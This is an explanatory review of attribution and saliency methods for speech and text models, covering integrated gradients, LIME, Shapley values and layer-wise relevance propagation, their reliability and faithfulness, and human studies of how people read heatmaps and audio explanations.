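# Attribution and Saliency Methods for Speech and Language Models, and How Reliable They Are

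## What does an attribution method compute, and what would make it reliable?

An attribution method, also called a saliency method, scores each part of a trained model's input by how much it contributed to one particular output. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, where the parts are pixels and the scores form a heatmap over the image, called a saliency map. Researchers now also use them on speech and text, for example to find which part of a recording determined the label of a spoken command, or which words made a model rate a review as negative.

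*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, treats a trained model as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a single score f(x). The score is the evidence for one class in a classifier, and usually the probability of a particular next word in a language model. An attribution is a second list of numbers, one for each part of the input.

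The input numbers represent different things in different models. Some speech models take a spectrogram, which is a table of the sound's energy by time and frequency. Others take a waveform, which is a sequence of amplitude values, commonly 16,000 per second for speech. They first pass the waveform through convolutional layers, which slide filters along the signal and produce one vector of numbers for roughly every 20 milliseconds of sound. A language model splits text into tokens, often pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. These vectors, for sound or for text, are called embeddings.

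Most current speech and language models then process the embeddings with a transformer, a stack of layers in which each position takes in a weighted sum of information from other positions. The model computes these weights, called attention weights, anew for each input. People often read these internal quantities as attributions, but researchers disagree about how closely they track the model's output.

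### Gradients

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly. In a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of coefficients (w₁, w₂). Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, gives w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, the two terms that add up to the score. Both interpretations are less reliable in a deep network, because the slope at x may differ greatly from the slope a short distance away. Samek and colleagues describe gradients that change so much faster than the prediction that they resemble white noise.

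Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients (IG), which takes in more than one point. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for "no information", such as a black image (for sound and text the right choice is far less obvious). IG averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the difference between the two:

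IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in f. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues usually came within 5% of the integral with 20 to 300 points, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to check that the scores add up. This check can reveal a poor approximation, but it cannot show that the credit went to the right inputs, because any other smooth path from x′ to x would also satisfy completeness while dividing the total differently.

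The argument for using a straight-line path rests on axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish errors in the attribution method from errors in the model. One of their axioms, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for two networks that compute the same function. IG is also the only path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Sarpong and Commey (2026) caution in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that although several sets of axioms single out IG, each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

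### Hiding parts of the input

Perturbation methods work without gradients. The user hides or alters parts of the input, runs the model again and records how the score moves. Occlusion, the simplest of them, hides one part at a time:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i)

Occlusion usually removes a part of the input by replacing it with a fixed value, so it also depends on a baseline. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works even on a model available only through an online service.

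Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hide many parts at once. Their method, LIME, makes a large number of variants of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing, and fits a linear formula to the model's scores on them:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if the variant keeps part i and 0 otherwise. The fit minimises the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all variants, where the weight π(z) shrinks as the variant gets further from the original. The coefficients φ₁ to φₙ are the attributions. For text, zᵢ records whether a word is present, even if the model works on embeddings. With 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of a large image network took them about ten minutes.

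Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the payoff of a joint effort among the players. Imagine revealing the parts of an input one by one in random order and noting how much the score changes as each part arrives. The Shapley value of a part is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out i, and f(S) is the score when only the parts in S are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this is the only method with LIME's linear form that has three properties: the attributions account for the whole score, a missing part gets zero, and a part's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem does not define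 f(S) when parts are absent. Computing exact values for n parts takes 2ⁿ evaluations. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, so users of larger inputs rely on sampling.

LIME and Shapley values are closer than they look. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if one swaps its weights for

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where k is the number of parts that the variant keeps and C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing them. This weight is infinite for the full and the empty input, which forces the formula to fit both exactly. LIME's own weights, by contrast, favour variants that resemble the original.

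### Passing the score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts at the output and works backwards. The output neuron's relevance is the score f(x). Each neuron k then divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they sent:

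Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. Under the conservation rule, the relevances in every layer add up to f(x). *What is relevant in a text document?* applied the procedure to text classifiers, with a separate set of relevances for each class. Transformers need further rules because their attention layers multiply activations by one another.

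Conservation is a weak constraint, as Bach and colleagues pointed out with a counterexample. In a numerical version of it, f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ and the input is (1, 1), so the score is 2. Dividing the score by the absolute size of each term gives 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. The total is right, but x₂ is credited with raising a score that it lowered. The proportional rule, which keeps the signs, gives 3 and −1, which also add up to 2 and make much more sense.

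LRP is attractive because it is fast. On one image network, Samek and colleagues produced 204 LRP explanations a second, compared with 5.8 for IG and 2.4 for occlusion. But the user needs access to every layer and has to choose a propagation rule for each.

### One function, several answers

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network like f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) to show what happens when a model saturates. In this example, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). x₁ and x₂ could represent the words "refund" and "broken" in a message, either of which is enough for the model to label it a complaint. The score is 1 with either word or both, and 0 with neither.

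At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so a small change in either input doesn't change the output. Both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times input. Occlusion gives f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0 for x₁, and the same for x₂.

IG follows the line of points (α, α), where the score is min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so each input gets 0.5. Shapley values also give each input 0.5, because the first input added raises the score from 0 to 1, the second adds nothing, and each input comes first in half of the orders.

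LIME's scores fall in between, depending on how it weights the variants. If the full input has weight 1, each one-word variant ½ and the empty variant ⅒, the best fit gives each word a score of 0.2. With equal weights, each word scores 0.5. The scores approach 0 as the weight of the empty variant approaches 0.

LRP's attributions depend on how the network is built. Consider the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. At (1, 1) the ReLU outputs 0, so if constants can receive relevance, LRP assigns all of it to the constant 1 and none to the inputs. If constants can't receive relevance, the proportional rule divides by zero. The network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes the same function for all non-negative inputs, but at the same point, with constants still excluded, LRP assigns 0.5 to each input. Implementation invariance forbids this dependence,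 and Sundararajan and colleagues give a different example of LRP violating it.

| Method | Access needed | Baseline | Runs of the model | Scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | gradients | none | one, and one backward pass | 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | gradients | zero, implicitly | one, and one backward pass | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | yes | typically 20–300, each with a backward pass | 0.5, 0.5 |
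| Occlusion | outputs only | yes | one per part, plus the original | 0, 0 |
| LIME | outputs only | yes | often thousands | between 0 and 0.5, by weighting |
| Shapley values | outputs only | yes | 2ⁿ, fewer with sampling | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LRP | weights and activations of every layer | none chosen by the user | one, and one backward pass | 0, 0 or 0.5, 0.5, by rule and network |

All of these numbers are correct. They differ because the evidence is redundant, which gives different answers to questions that otherwise have similar ones. Occlusion gives each word 0 because deleting that word alone does not lower the score. The values of 0.5 come from dividing the rise from 0 to 1 equally between the two words. It would be wrong to conclude from the 0 that the model ignores the word, or from the 0.5 that deleting the word would halve the score. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) make the general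 point in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that each method describes a mathematical property of the model's function, and that calling this property "importance" is a further step that needs justification.

IG and Shapley values agree here only because the two inputs play identical roles. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, IG gives the whole score to x₁, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

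This kind of redundancy is common in language. A prompt may state an instruction twice, and *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) measures how much an attribution method splits credit between the copies, counting less splitting as better. Yet one of the axioms behind Shapley values requires interchangeable parts to receive equal shares. Whether splitting is a flaw seems to depend on whether the user wants to know about the instruction as a whole or about each copy. The paper measures the stability of rankings separately, which is sensible because its method, RISE, split credit less than the methods it was compared with even where its rankings were slightly less stable.

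### Faithfulness, reliability and plausibility

We can know what a score means and still not know whether to trust it. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) borrow the distinction between validity and reliability from measurement theory, which was developed in psychology and education to judge tests of abstract qualities. Validity is how well a method measures the quantity of interest. For attributions, this is largely the same as faithfulness, which is whether the highlighted parts are the ones the output depends on. Reliability is whether the method gives the same answer when the measurement is repeated under similar conditions.

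"Similar conditions" can be as close as the same model and the same input. The gradient is then identical on every run, which proves little, but LIME may give different results because it draws its variants of the input at random. Shen and colleagues set a harder condition by comparing copies of a speech model that differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning.

Psychometrics supports testing reliability before validity. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), the correlation between a measure and whatever it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A test with reliability 0.49 can therefore show a correlation of 0.7 at most. The formula is about correlations, so it does not apply exactly to the overlap between heatmaps, but the same reasoning holds. If an attribution is mostly noise, no experiment can show that it is faithful.

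A method can give consistent results and still be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on language models as judges of text, distinguishes random from systematic measurement error, and a systematic error is the same every time. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, is an example. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image networks and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, until every layer was random. Plain gradient maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same throughout, on every architecture and dataset tested. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

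*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies to this criticism by treating the choice of task as a confounding factor. It constructs tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation do equally well in a modified version of the test, so how a method does depends partly on the task. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the methods outright, but the original maps still could not have helped anyone debug the networks, because the networks' weights made no difference to the maps.

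Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses a hypothetical system that draws heatmaps over text to show how much plausibility can differ from faithfulness. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking heatmaps, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

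Real maps can mislead viewers in a similar way. Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network and could still see the outline of a bird in the IG and gradient-times-input maps, even though the rank correlation between the new signed scores and the original ones had dropped to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one.

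They also doubt that any method will be faithful in every case. An explanation simplifies the model, so a search for inputs where the two differ will always succeed. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

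## Why is a sound or a sentence harder to explain than a picture?

A heatmap over a photograph works largely because viewers can see which part of the picture it highlights. If the highest scores fall on a dog's ear, viewers can recognise the ear, even though each pixel is only a few numbers for brightness and colour. Recordings and sentences each lack some of the properties that make this possible.

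| | Picture | Recorded speech | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value alone | means little, but neighbours form visible shapes | means nothing to a reader | a readable word or piece of a word |
| Number of scores | 50,176 for 224 × 224 pixels | 48,000 for three seconds at 16,000 samples a second | about ten for a sentence that takes three seconds to say |
| Slight changes to a value | possible | possible | impossible for a word, possible for its embedding |
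| Length | usually fixed by resizing | varies | varies |
| Neighbouring values | similar | very similar, and the wave repeats itself | often independent, and one word can reverse the meaning |
| Output | usually one label | one label or a whole transcript | one label or a whole text |

A typical image and three seconds of speech have about the same number of scores, so the number is not the main difficulty. People can take in 50,000 pixels at a glance because they see shapes, but a plot of 48,000 amplitude values shows little more than where the recording is loud and where it is quiet.

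Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* with a model that classifies the frequency of a pure tone. Frequency is a property of the whole wave, so a map that highlights only some peaks doesn't explain the classification. The same problem arose with a model that classifies a speaker's sex from the waveform. LRP spread its scores fairly evenly over the loud part of the recording, which suggested no strategy. When they converted the scores from time to frequency, the highest ones fell between 180 and 200 Hz and on the overtones of that pitch, a pattern typical of female voices.

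A spectrogram looks like a picture but differs from a photograph in two ways, which Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) point out in *audioLIME*. First, an object in a photograph hides whatever is behind it, while overlapping sounds add together, so a single cell of a spectrogram can contain energy from both a voice and a guitar. Second, the parts of one sound can lie far apart. A sung note appears as a stack of separate bands, one for the pitch and one for each overtone. A rectangle can enclose an object in a photograph, but on a spectrogram it may cut through one sound and include pieces of two others.

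Redundancy is a particular problem for perturbation methods. At 16,000 samples a second, a voice with a pitch of 200 Hz repeats its wave roughly every 80 samples, so hiding one sample removes almost no information. Hiding samples one at a time would therefore give scores near zero throughout. The user has to hide longer stretches, and their length then affects the result. In text, by contrast, removing one word can reverse the meaning, as when deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves the fluent sentence "the film was good."

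Recordings and sentences vary in length, which makes their saliency maps harder to compare. The same word can start at different times in two recordings, so averaging their maps position by position mixes up unrelated sounds. Many classifiers need inputs of equal length, so developers add silence to the shorter ones. Vielhaben and colleagues, for example, padded recordings of spoken digits with zeros to 8,000 values. A plain gradient can give this padding a score because it is part of the input.

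A transcript multiplies the scores again, because each output token needs its own attribution. Ten tokens from three seconds of speech make 480,000 scores.

Text has the advantage that people can read its units. LIME can use the words of a sentence as they are, whereas images need an algorithm to group pixels into regions and recordings need some equivalent. But a readable word can still have a puzzling score. If a map marks "with" as evidence of a positive review, the reader still doesn't know why that word matters.

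### Choosing what to score in speech

With speech, the user first has to choose which features of the signal to score. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Speech Models*, consider this choice a key challenge for the field, since scores for features that nobody can interpret explain very little, however good the attribution method is. They compare features by richness and granularity. Richness is how many dimensions of speech the features capture: time, intensity (heard as loudness) and frequency (heard as pitch, and also what distinguishes one speech sound from another). Granularity is how finely the features divide the signal.

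Speech is hard to explain partly because it carries more than words. Fucci and colleagues compare "You got the joke right" with "You got the joke, right?", which differ only in pauses and intonation. If a model tells them apart by the rise in pitch at the end, a saliency map that covers only time can highlight the last word but cannot show that the model relied on pitch.

The usual inputs to speech models differ in how much of this a person can recover:

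- A waveform shows timing and amplitude, but even an expert can rarely read pitch or individual speech sounds from it. The speech model wav2vec takes this input.
- A spectrogram shows time, frequency and intensity, usually in frames of about 25 milliseconds, and phoneticians have long experience in reading it. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, takes this input.
- Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) compress each frame's spectrum into a short list of numbers. They suit some speech recognisers well, but phoneticians rarely use them.

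Fucci and colleagues want explanations to be accurate (their word for faithful) and meaningful (understandable to the user). They relate meaningfulness to plausibility, but the two correspond only loosely, because a map can be easy to understand and still unconvincing, for instance if it clearly highlights a silence.

For accuracy, they recommend scoring every dimension of the model's input. They criticise earlier work that explained two speech recognisers by scoring the waveform, even though one recogniser took spectrograms and the other MFCCs. Scoring the MFCCs directly would be more accurate, but hardly anyone could connect the result to a sound. They consider spectrograms the best compromise. Studies that scored spectrograms found that speech recognisers rely on high-energy regions, and that a speaker-gender classifier relies on the low frequencies associated with pitch. A layperson would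 still need help to interpret scores on a spectrogram.

Some researchers align a recording with its transcript and score whole words or phonemes (the individual sounds of a language). The results are easy to read, but the models process much shorter frames, and it is unclear whether speech recognisers depend on stretches shorter or longer than a word. Scoring whole words assumes an answer to that question. Fucci and colleagues prefer to score the smallest units first and then combine the scores into phonemes or words as needed.

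This is good advice for methods such as IG, whose scores add up to a meaningful total. It can fail badly for occlusion, because neighbouring frames of a long vowel are redundant, like "refund" and "broken" in the complaint example. Hiding any one frame may change nothing, so the frames' scores could add up to almost zero even when the output depends completely on the vowel. Hiding the whole vowel at once would reveal the dependence. The choice between summing and averaging scores also matters, because a sum favours long words.

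### What people make of the maps

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked people without machine learning expertise which explanations they preferred. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and ran separate studies on images, tweets, one-second spoken commands and heartbeat recordings. Each question showed an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and participants chose the explanation they preferred. After removing people who answered too quickly or failed check questions, the researchers had 4,970 answers from 455 people.

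The study compared five attribution-style methods with explanation by example, which presents the training items whose activations inside the network are most similar to those of the input. The five included SHAP, which approximates Shapley values; Anchor, which looks for if-then rules that keep the prediction the same; and Grad-CAM++, which combines gradients with the activations of a late convolutional layer. Each percentage is how often participants chose a method when it was one of the two options.

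| Method | Images | Text | Speech | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |
| Gradient map | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |

Text was the only domain where participants preferred an attribution to examples. This may partly be because the examples for text were worse, since the nearest tweets often seemed unrelated to the input. For speech, participants watched a video in which a bar moved across a highlighted waveform while the recording played, but the highlights were still not popular. Jeyakumar and colleagues left LIME out of the speech study because they found it hard to adapt.

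These results are about plausibility, since the participants could not know what the models relied on. Jeyakumar and colleagues suspect that attributions lost votes when they highlighted the sky around an aeroplane or a part of a recording without speech. Those highlights may well have been correct. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), one reviewer objected that evaluating explanations is an ill-posed problem and that the study did not address this. The objection is fair, although developers can still learn from the study what their users are likely to accept. A similar training recording also does not show which part of the recording being explained mattered, which is what attribution tries to identify.

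Even readers who like a text heatmap may misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with every word shaded in red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model. The shades were random, so any systematic effect of the words themselves had to come from the readers.

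The shade had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, so people did use the map, but other things also affected their answers. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell. They were also higher for words with strong positive or negative sentiment, in short sentences, and towards the end of the session. People also judged shades relative to the rest of the sentence. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why it would be important, so the rating reflected their own reasoning rather than the model's.

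Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers who gave 3,750 ratings in a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people who gave 9,000 ratings, this time with real IG scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. Most other effects appeared in only one or two. Sentiment, for example, had no significant effect in the study with IG. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect of word length with Wikipedia texts, for both random scores and SHAP values.

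Replacing the shading with bars is an easy way to reduce this distortion. In the third study, some sentences had a bar above each word instead of shading, and the effect of word length practically disappeared. People still judged words relative to their neighbours. Schuff and colleagues also tried adjusting the colours to cancel the predicted errors, which removed the drift over the session but introduced a different distortion by word length.

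None of these ratings measure whether an explanation helps people do a task. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter tested this in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), using a "placebo explanation", a bar chart of random importance scores. Their 796 participants each saw ten pairs of charts for two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and had to choose which model would be more accurate. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right answer.

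Each participant saw only one kind of chart, which showed random scores, SHAP values, or the coefficients of a linear model (ridge or lasso regression). Half saw a "dense" version of the data with 19 numerical features, and the rest saw a "sparse" version with eight more, most of them yes-or-no categories.

| Percentage correct | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
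| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

On sparse data, people shown placebo charts, which were random and contained no information about the models, were still right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants chose the model with the lower displayed error, which would have given the right answer in six of the ten sparse pairs and five of the ten dense ones. SHAP's 69.5% on sparse data is almost 20 points better than guessing, but only about 9 points better than the placebo. On dense data, SHAP was 3 points better than the placebo.

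Ridge regression did worse than the placebo on sparse data, even though its charts showed the model's exact coefficients. The charts may have distracted people from a useful clue. House prices are very different from speech, so the percentages do not carry over, but the control group would be just as valuable in a study of listeners or readers.

### Explanations for the ear

Highlighted waveforms are hard to read, so several groups have tried to present the explanation as sound. The user hears an excerpt that should contain what influenced the model's output, with everything else removed or turned down.

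An early method, SLIME, applied LIME to blocks of time and frequency in a spectrogram. In large-scale experiments, *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (2020) found that SLIME's output depends on what fills the hidden blocks and on how many variants of the spectrogram the user generates. The blocks also tend not to line up with individual sounds. In audioLIME, Haunschmid and colleagues therefore replaced the blocks with the output of a source separation program, which splits a song into parts such as vocals, drums, bass and piano. audioLIME cuts each part into time segments and uses LIME to score each segment by switching it on and off. The highest-scoring segments are already audio, so the user can listen to them.

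Haunschmid and colleagues tested this on 100 songs and two models that assign tags such as "rock". Given only the top-scoring segments, a model produced the original tag more often than when given SLIME's segments or randomly chosen segments with positive scores. They described two examples but did not run a listening study. In one example, a song tagged "female vocalist", the top segments contained a woman singing, and they concluded that the model had learned the right concept. This is weak evidence, since anyone would expect to hear a woman singing. The method also depends on the separation program, which handles only a few kinds of source. In a recording of one person speaking, the program has little to separate, so the explanation consists mostly of time segments.

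Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, learn the parts from data. Their starting point is non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram X as a product WH. Each column of W is a recurring pattern of frequencies, and each row of H records how strongly one pattern is present over time. They first learn a fixed set of patterns, 100 of them for a benchmark with 50 kinds of environmental sound. A small network then reads the classifier's hidden layers and produces H. Its training has two main goals: WH should reconstruct the recording, and a simple weighted sum based on H should reproduce the classifier's output. The relevance of pattern k for class c is

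rₖ = zₖθ꜀ₖ / maxₗ |zₗθ꜀ₗ|

where zₖ is the pattern's activation pooled over time and θ꜀ₖ is its weight for the class. The method keeps the patterns above a threshold and turns their share of the spectrogram back into audio.

Fifteen listeners compared Listen to Interpret's results with SLIME's on ten street recordings from New York. They rated from 0 to 100 how well each excerpt matched the part of the recording associated with the predicted class. They preferred Listen to Interpret for music, dogs and alert signals, and SLIME for the impact of machinery, with no clear preference for the other classes. In a separate test on the environmental sounds, the weighted sum that produces the relevances had the same top class as the classifier for only 65.7% of recordings. For the rest, the part of the system that supplies the explanation in effect predicted a different class, and a listener would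 have no way to notice.

L-MAC, which Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, introduced, does without a set of patterns. A decoder network reads the classifier's hidden layers and produces a mask M, which selects parts of the spectrogram X. Its training minimises

λᵢₙ · L(f(M ⊙ X), y) − λₒᵤₜ · L(f((1 − M) ⊙ X), y) + R(M)

Here y is the class the classifier chose for the full recording, L is the classification error with respect to y, and ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. The first term rewards masks that preserve the decision, the second rewards masks that select parts whose removal destroys it, and R(M) favours small masks. The method then turns the selected part of the spectrogram back into sound using the original recording's phase, the timing of the waves at each frequency.

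Fifteen people rated excerpts from L-MAC and Listen to Interpret from 0 to 100, and were told to consider both audio quality and the match with the class. On five mixtures of two sounds, L-MAC averaged 64.0 and Listen to Interpret 50.8. Paissan and colleagues then fine-tuned L-MAC's decoder to keep its output closer to the original sound, which raised its average to 66.7. But one measure of faithfulness, the share of recordings for which the classifier was more confident about the excerpt than about the full recording, fell from 60.63% to 37.62% on the same type of mixture. More selective fine-tuning raised the average rating to 67.2 and lowered the faithfulness measure less, to 45.87%.

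*LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024), the successor to L-MAC, produces the waveform directly with a network designed for source separation. A setting α controls how much the mask depends on the classifier's hidden layers and how much on the recording itself. In a study with 19 listeners, the versions with α at 1 and 0.75 got higher ratings than L-MAC. The version with α = 0 does not use the hidden layers when it makes the excerpt, although its training involved the classifier's outputs. Listeners rated it about as highly as L-MAC, and the classifier assigned its excerpts the original class 86% of the time, compared with 91% for α = 0.75 and 42% for L-MAC on the same data. It seems that a network can do well on such a measure by learning to extract clean sounds that the classifier recognises, without using information about how the classifier processed the particular recording.

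The central problem with judging explanations by ear is that an explanation can sound plausible without reflecting what the classifier used. The listeners in these studies heard an excerpt, knew the predicted class and rated how well the two matched. A good source separation program with no access to the classifier could get excellent ratings by returning a clean bark for the class "dog". If the classifier had relied on the echo of the yard instead, the bark would be a plausible but completely unfaithful explanation. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that understandability is not necessarily related to faithfulness and needs a separate evaluation. Mancini and colleagues chose some of their training settings partly by listening to the results, which makes it easier for plausibility to influence the method itself.

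Praher, Prinz and colleagues, including Widmer, one of audioLIME's developers, later tested whether LIME finds the real causes in audio. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021), they altered recordings to make a classifier make mistakes, so they knew which parts of the input could be responsible. LIME did not necessarily identify those parts. The researchers also criticise the habit of accepting an explanation because it matches what people expect.

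An explanation can also be faithful but sound wrong. *AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) is about detecting disease from poultry sounds, where a classifier may learn to rely on the hum of a ventilation system. An excerpt full of hum would then be an accurate explanation of a bad classifier. Madabushi and colleagues count such explanations as unreliable and designed a score that penalises them, because they want explanations to contain real signs of disease. For a developer looking for faults, though, the hum is the most useful result the method could return.

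### Is attribution any use in practice?

Some critics doubt that even faithful attribution would be very useful. An attribution concerns one input and one output, while engineers mostly need to know what a model will do with inputs they have not tried. For inputs they have tried, they can more simply run the model on a test set, collect the cases where it behaves oddly and look for what those cases have in common. If this finds the same faults, the heatmap adds nothing. This view fits the findings that Jeyakumar's participants preferred examples and that SHAP was only slightly more helpful than random charts on dense data. Attribution methods have also done poorly at finding flaws that researchers planted in image classifiers.

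The best reason to use attributions here is that they can reveal shortcuts that test errors miss. If every recording of a sick flock comes from a barn with a noisy fan, a classifier can learn to detect the fan instead of the illness. The test recordings probably contain the same noise, so the classifier gets them right and there are no errors to examine. Someone could sort the recordings by fan noise, but only if they already suspected the fan, and an attribution can give them a reason to suspect it. Vielhaben and colleagues used frequency scores to expose this kind of behaviour in an audio classifier and a heartbeat classifier. Researchers call it a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

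Attributions have also helped people attack a model. Ziegler and colleagues showed in 2022 that scores on individual tokens could guide people editing a text to fool a classifier. This partly answers the objection, since the edited texts were new inputs, but the search stayed close to existing examples and took a lot of human work.

In both cases the attribution supplied a guess. Confirming it takes an experiment, such as removing the fan noise or changing the speaker's pitch and running the model again, so an attribution is useful to the extent that it reduces the number of experiments needed. The reduction is small for a ten-word review, because anyone can delete each word in turn. It could be large for an hour of audio or a prompt of many pages, where nobody can try everything. A fair test would give one group of engineers attributions, a second group the same amount of time with test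 examples, and a third group random scores, then count how many planted shortcuts each group finds.

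## What does audio preprocessing do to an attribution?

Software usually transforms a recording several times before a neural network receives it. Each step changes what an attribution score refers to, and some steps discard information that no attribution method can recover.

### From a recording to the model's input

*XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical preprocessing chain for a classifier of city noises. The chain cuts one second of sound, recorded at 16,000 samples a second, into frames of 800 samples and converts them into a log-mel spectrogram of 64 frequency bands by 20 frames.

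| Step | Result for one second | Information lost | What one score refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 16,000 amplitudes | frequencies above 8,000 Hz | the amplitude at one instant |
| Short-time Fourier transform | 20 frames of 401 complex numbers | none | one frequency during 50 milliseconds |
| Magnitude | 20 × 401 numbers | phase | the strength of that frequency |
| Mel filters | 20 × 64 numbers | fine frequency detail | the strength of a band of frequencies |
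| Logarithm | 20 × 64 numbers | almost none | the band's level, on a scale of ratios |
| Normalisation, here or on the waveform | same size | overall loudness, if done per recording | a level relative to the average |

The short-time Fourier transform represents each frame as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). Together, the magnitudes and phases are enough to rebuild the waveform exactly, but most classifiers use only the magnitudes.

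Mel filters then merge neighbouring frequencies into bands that are evenly spaced in perceived pitch. With 64 bands up to 8,000 Hz, neighbouring band centres are about 28 Hz apart at the bottom of the range and 330 Hz at the top. A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has an overtone every 200 Hz, so a band near the top contains about three of them, and the band's attribution score cannot show which one mattered.

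Despite this loss of information, a user can still carry scores back to the waveform. Every step after sampling has a gradient almost everywhere, so the user can treat these steps as extra layers at the front of the model. *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier* (2026) applies IG in this way to a log-mel classifier and gets a signed score for each of 320,000 waveform samples.

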